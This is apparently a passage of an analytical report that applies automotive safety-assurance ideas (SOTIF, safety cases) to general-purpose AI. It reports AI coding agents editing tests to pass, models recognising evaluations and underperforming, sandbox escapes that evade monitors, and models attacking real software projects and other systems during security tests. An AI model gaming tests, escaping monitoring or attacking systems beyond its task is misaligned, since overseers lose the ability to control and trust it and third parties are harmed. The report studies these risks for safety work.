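But the documents mostly describe how a model should behave, rather than what it will be used for. The AEB specification sets a detection range and records how fog shortens it, while the Model Spec's principle "Don't be sycophantic" has no such threshold and no list of conditions in which the model is known to fail. A principle of honesty also does not specify that the hospital's letter must include every current medicine. Other parts of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* come closer to an ODD. Signatories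 must describe how they expect people to use the model, explain their assumptions about how others will build it into products, and name foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company that builds a particular product still has to add that product's limits and required performance.

Khlaaf's more basic objection to treating a statement of intent as a safety standard is that making a system behave as people want is a matter of requirements, while safety concerns the harm that can result even when the system meets them. SOTIF is based on the same distinction, so a behaviour specification itself needs a hazard analysis.

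### Aims that nobody intended

A model might also pursue an aim that isn't in any specification. For example, a developer might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the agent might learn to make tests pass by any available means. It would usually fix the program, but when a bug is hard to fix and the agent has permission to edit the tests, it would change the tests instead.

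SOTIF's definition can cover this case. Nothing has broken, and the reward did not fully specify what the developer wanted. The triggering condition is a hard bug combined with tests that the model can edit. McDermid and colleagues likewise list reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, as a general cause of failure that engineers could interpret for each use. A design review could easily miss reward hacking because, as Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

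The argument for a new category is that SOTIF's methods assume that testing for a weakness does not change it. Fog is equally thick whether or not anyone is assessing the car. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Such a model could pass every test without being safe in service. Fog also does not adapt to a radar added to a car, so the radar stays useful. If the developer of the coding agent adds a monitor for edited tests and continues training, the agent may instead learn to write the expected answers directly into the program. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model had attacked a real software project during one of its tests that July.

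The most workable answer is to keep the term functional insufficiency for the cause and add a subcategory for weaknesses that can respond to tests and safeguards. For ordinary insufficiencies, such as the guessed unit, a team can sample typical conversations and count errors. For the added subcategory, the team should analyse the model as it would a human attacker, asking what the model could do with its permissions if it exploited every gap. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, so a SOTIF process for general-purpose AI would have to add that analysis.

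## Whether the evidence could be produced for general-purpose AI

The formula that gave 11.5 million km of test driving for automatic emergency braking (AEB) also works for conversations. Suppose a chatbot's developer accepts at most one severe harm, such as a fatal overdose, per 100 million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the model stays below that rate, the developer needs

−ln(0.05) × 100 million ≈ 300 million

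representative conversations without a severe harm. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have that many in three days.

Developers can also search that much text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, carried out after Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The transcripts came from evaluations, training and similar sources, so the scan provides little evidence about ordinary users.

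At 100 million conversations a day, the limit allows one severe harm every day. If society would tolerate a catastrophe at most once in 1,000 years, the same service would have to run for about 3,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard. Counting conversations can therefore support claims about harm to individuals, such as from a wrong dose, but developers need another kind of argument for catastrophes.

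### Why volume is not enough

A car records the deceleration when AEB wrongly brakes for a road sign, but if a parent gives a child too much paracetamol on an AI's advice, the overdose happens after the conversation ends and the developer's log contains only a confident answer. If reviewers recognise one severe harm in ten, 300 million conversations without a recognised harm support a limit of only one severe harm per 10 million conversations. The developer would need 3 billion to support the original limit of one per 100 million.

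Automated detectors miss cases too. Before the large scan, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to detect models that cheat in its tests. AISI checked the monitor against cheating examples that people had identified, but still treats its counts as lower bounds. A more sensitive detector misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. If it flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, reviewers have 300,000 to read, which would take one person about 15 years at five minutes each.

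A developer could count wrong doses instead of overdoses, just as an AEB team counts needless stops instead of collisions. If one wrong dose in 1,000 leads to severe harm, the tolerable rate of wrong doses is one per 100,000 conversations, and 300,000 conversations without one are enough. But the limit has to cover every kind of harm. If 50 kinds share it equally, and one error in 1,000 leads to severe harm for each, then each kind requires 15 million conversations without an error. The ratio of errors to severe harm is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how many parents check the packet.

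Before release, representative conversations are scarce. A pilot with 10,000 users who each have five conversations a day would take more than 16 years to reach 300 million conversations. The developer could replay old conversations through the new model, but this is an open-loop test because, from the second message on, the user is replying to the old model. People also find new uses for a more capable model. Those who asked the old one to draft letters may let the new one send them.

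If the developer releases the model first and counts harms afterwards, users bear the risk of the test. A model with ten times the accepted rate of severe harm would cause about 30 severe harms in 300 million conversations. A gradual release would limit the damage if somebody noticed the first harm, which would occur after about 10 million conversations on average.

Even if testing finds no severe harm, attackers can later push the rate of harm above the limit. Suppose a model completes its 300 million conversations without a severe harm, and a week later someone publishes wording that defeats its safeguards. If 10,000 people use the wording during the next 300 million conversations, and one in 100 of them causes severe harm with the answer, the rate is one per 3 million, more than 30 times the limit. The developer can pay skilled people to look for such wording before release and record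 how long they need. These records are useful evidence, but there is no accepted way to convert hours of failed attacks into a rate of harm.

Finally, the model keeps changing. Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The time between such releases is long enough to collect three days of conversations but too short for a long pilot. A new system prompt or connected tool can also change behaviour between versions, and the developer then has to justify reusing the old evidence.

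### When a model recognises a test

The formula assumes that the system behaves in the test as it does in service. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption. Their software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then, and the EU later added on-road measurements. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed that behaviour, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

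Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, measured it by counting how often a model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, and by asking models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

How much this distorts a test depends on four numbers: how often the model suspects a test during tests (t) and during ordinary use (d), and its rate of harmful behaviour with suspicion (r₁) and without it (r₀). The test measures

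t·r₁ + (1 − t)·r₀

while users experience

d·r₁ + (1 − d)·r₀

In the following invented cases, t is 96% and r₀ is one harmful act per million conversations.

| With suspicion, the model behaves | Suspicion in ordinary use | Rate in tests, per million | Rate in use, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Never | 0.04 | 1 |
| Perfectly | As often as in tests | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same as without it | Any | 1 | 1 |
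| Five times worse | Never | 4.84 | 1 |

In the first row, the test understates the risk by a factor of 25, so 300 million clean test conversations provide only as much evidence as 12 million from an accurate test. In the second and third rows, the test is accurate even though the model almost always classifies the conversation as a likely test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

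The finding establishes t for one model in one set of tests, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere unless someone shows that the suspicion made no difference. It does not establish that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. It also does not give the corresponding figure for ordinary work, and a model that always wonders whether it is being tested would belong in the second row.

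Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Investigators using tools that read the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A choice might be a harmless remark about the test or a decision to hold back from an attack.

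Earlier models mentioned tests less often. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the rate was 12.7% to 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.5% to 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. Rates vary by scenario, so the rise to 96% may partly reflect differences between scenarios. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

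More realistic tests help up to a point. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant and ran ordinary programming tasks with them. The model best at telling these tests from real use was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models still judged scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research to be more test-like than real use. The researchers think some of this may be unavoidable, because developers want to test dangerous situations that models rarely meet in real work.

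A model's misbehaviour should probably count against it even when it takes the situation for a simulation, although the fourth row of the table might seem to excuse it. The evidence comes from AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked the people behind a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model that makes this mistake in a test can also make it in service. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real, though good behaviour under that belief deserves less weight.

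### Safety cases for frontier models

Since neither counting nor testing is enough, developers and researchers have turned to safety cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues from numbered claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that a severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The claims express likelihood in words, whereas the AEB case used rates, so an assessor cannot calculate what would refute them. Anthropic can still revise its claims in response to evidence. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because of the incidents in security tests.

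In 2025, Google DeepMind published a more explicit argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the argument, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests on substitute tasks show that Gemini lacks at least one.

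*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0, the method that requires a team to search for reasons to doubt its own claims. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it independently, then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, checked each step of the argument and wrote countercases.

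A SOTIF assessor would recognise several of their findings. The case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" means one research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. And it has no expiry condition, even though it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer is working to improve. For AEB, this would be like arguing that needless braking is harmless because the brakes are weak, while another team is fitting stronger ones.

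The reviewers also disputed the central premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither event involved stealth. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, whereas a scheming model would still have to get a harmful change past whoever reviews its work. But it may only need to do so once, which is much easier than what the safety case assumes it must do.

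The reviewers had no access to unpublished documents, which may answer some of their questions, though Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed Assurance 2.0, was one of the reviewers, so their favourable view of the method is not independent. They found one step of Assurance 2.0, a formal weighing of the evidence, thought-provoking but not directly useful. They also praised the case for being clearer than most public justifications, and that clarity made a detailed review possible.

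A second group examined the organisation around a model. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, imagined a typical AI company that lets an AI coding agent change its internal software. They reconstructed the safeguards from public documents and applied three methods:

- **System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. It produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents name someone who may expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who may restrict it.
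- **System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)**, which an earlier section applied to AEB, identified hazards such as safeguards that no longer match what a new model can do.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** looks at how small variations in everyday work add up. Reviewers who have seen a hundred good changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully.

According to the analysis, a 30-minute monitoring delay may also be too long, which in SOTIF terms would be like braking late. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 180 before anyone reacts.

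These results are based on what companies have published, and a company may well have someone who can restrict an agent without saying so. Other analysts might also draw the control structure differently. Carlucci and colleagues produced no rates because, they say, there is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps with probabilities, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate them. The methods are better suited to identifying which documents an assessor should request.

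*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the whole approach of AI safety cases so far. It says that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Some also cite evidence for a broad claim, such as that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports it. The result can be what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that only confirms a decision already made.

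The abilities of general-purpose AI emerge from training in ways nobody designs, so a safety argument has to rely more on tests than it does for an engine. But developers still choose the training data, the rewards and the permissions they give an agent, and they could record why. If a coding agent learned to edit its own tests, an assessor could look for the cause in a safety case that began with the choice of reward, but not in one that began with the finished model and contained only a test score.

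A University of York group that included Habli had proposed a broader structure a year earlier, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument addresses safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical and social evidence so that others can trace it, and builds on established safety practice, in which the context and the size of the risk determine how much evidence is enough. It is meant for both narrow systems and general-purpose models. The paper illustrates the structure with examples but does not present a completed case for a model in service.

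### Four designs for a standard

Carlucci and colleagues note that no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI models. Anyone writing one has to decide what the evidence should be about. Four designs are under discussion, and they differ mainly in what has to be proved and who has to prove it.

McDermid and colleagues and Khlaaf support certifying each application. The hospital that drafts discharge letters would have to supply a hazard analysis, an error rate for its own letters, and evidence that doctors read them. This design is the closest to SOTIF, and the hospital could produce the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the letters it sends contains a medicine error, it would have to check about 3,000 sent letters and find no such errors.

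The main objection is that open chatbots, and agents that can operate any program on a computer, have no single application. Supporters can reply that regulators need to certify only uses with serious consequences. Certifying a hospital's AI system would protect its patients, but not someone who asks an open chatbot the same medical question, or the victims of someone who uses the chatbot to plan an attack.

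A developer could certify its model for stated conditions of use. The ultrasonic sensor for warehouse robots has this kind of certificate. Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI is a starting point for defining those conditions. The developer might, for example, certify one version for summarising typed English medical notes of up to 20 pages, state the measured rate of omitted medicines, and require a clinician to check every summary. The hospital could then concentrate on testing its own software and staff.

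McDermid and colleagues' experience with the electric motor counts against this design, since even that simple part behaved differently in each car. A certificate can deal with this by covering only the listed uses and leaving responsibility for any other use to whoever wants it. It would then cover much less than developers advertise. It would also apply to only one version, so customers would need to be able to keep using that version while the developer collected evidence for the next.

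**Developers can surround the model with simpler, checked guards.** Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for a learned model. They therefore want to trust the model as little as possible and rely on less complex systems around it. For an agent that pays refunds, the guard could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment above €100 and stop the agent after 50 payments a day. The company would then lose at most €5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does. It would have to prove that the guard works and that the agent cannot get around it, but it would not need to establish an error rate for the model.

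No such code can tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous. A guard for text has to interpret it, so it usually contains another AI model, which may share the first one's weaknesses. Guards that watch an agent's actions are also becoming less effective. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

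Reading the model's reasoning as well would catch more, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who present these findings in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. The head of the testing organisation Apollo Research gave a similar warning to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*).

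Bloomfield and Rushby anticipated part of the objection. They accept that some guards will need AI and suggest layering several different guards, each with a narrow task. The sandbox results give this some support, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox forces a model to use such actions to escape, so the two guards together protect better than either alone.

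Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and a model that crosses one gets stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company therefore released a public version with filters on these subjects and gave a version with looser filters only to vetted customers. The evidence consists of capability tests, trials with human participants and attacks on the filters.

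This is the only one of the four designs that starts from deliberate abuse, which SOTIF leaves out. Its weak point is that unless it is clear what number would cross the threshold, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. In a trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model did not cross the next biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have done so.

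Developers could fix the threshold before the test, as an AEB team does, for example at a feasibility score of 6 in any report. They would have to revise it as they learned more, but outsiders could see each revision. A fixed threshold does not help if a model deliberately underperforms, so this design depends more than the other three on solving the problem of models recognizing tests. The design also provides no evidence about ordinary errors, such as confusing pounds with kilograms, which a model far below every threshold can still make.

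The designs can be combined, and dividing them by type of harm seems the most practical. That would mean an assessed application for the hospital's letters, a guard for the refund agent, and thresholds for weapons. The open chatbot's everyday advice would have the weakest evidence, because only the developer's own monitoring would cover it.

### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act already contains parts of the last design. Since August 2025, its Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on a model the information they need. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents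 and protect the models against theft. Neither article sets a maximum rate of harm or a minimum amount of testing.

Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*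 (October 2026).

The delayed duties for high-risk applications, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, correspond to the first design. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support these duties, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and quality management. Because the standards are for high-risk systems, they will not cover how the developer of a general-purpose model can show that it is safe. Until a European standard for such models exists, the Act lets providers use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

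California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, as Carlucci and colleagues note. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

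Outside testing still depends largely on agreements with the developers. The research organisation METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It worked mainly through the kind of interface customers use, with some further information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company had released Mythos 5.1 two months earlier without submitting it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before.

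Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for compulsory outside testing, including risk assessments and evaluators who work inside the companies, and for government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the risk is acceptable.
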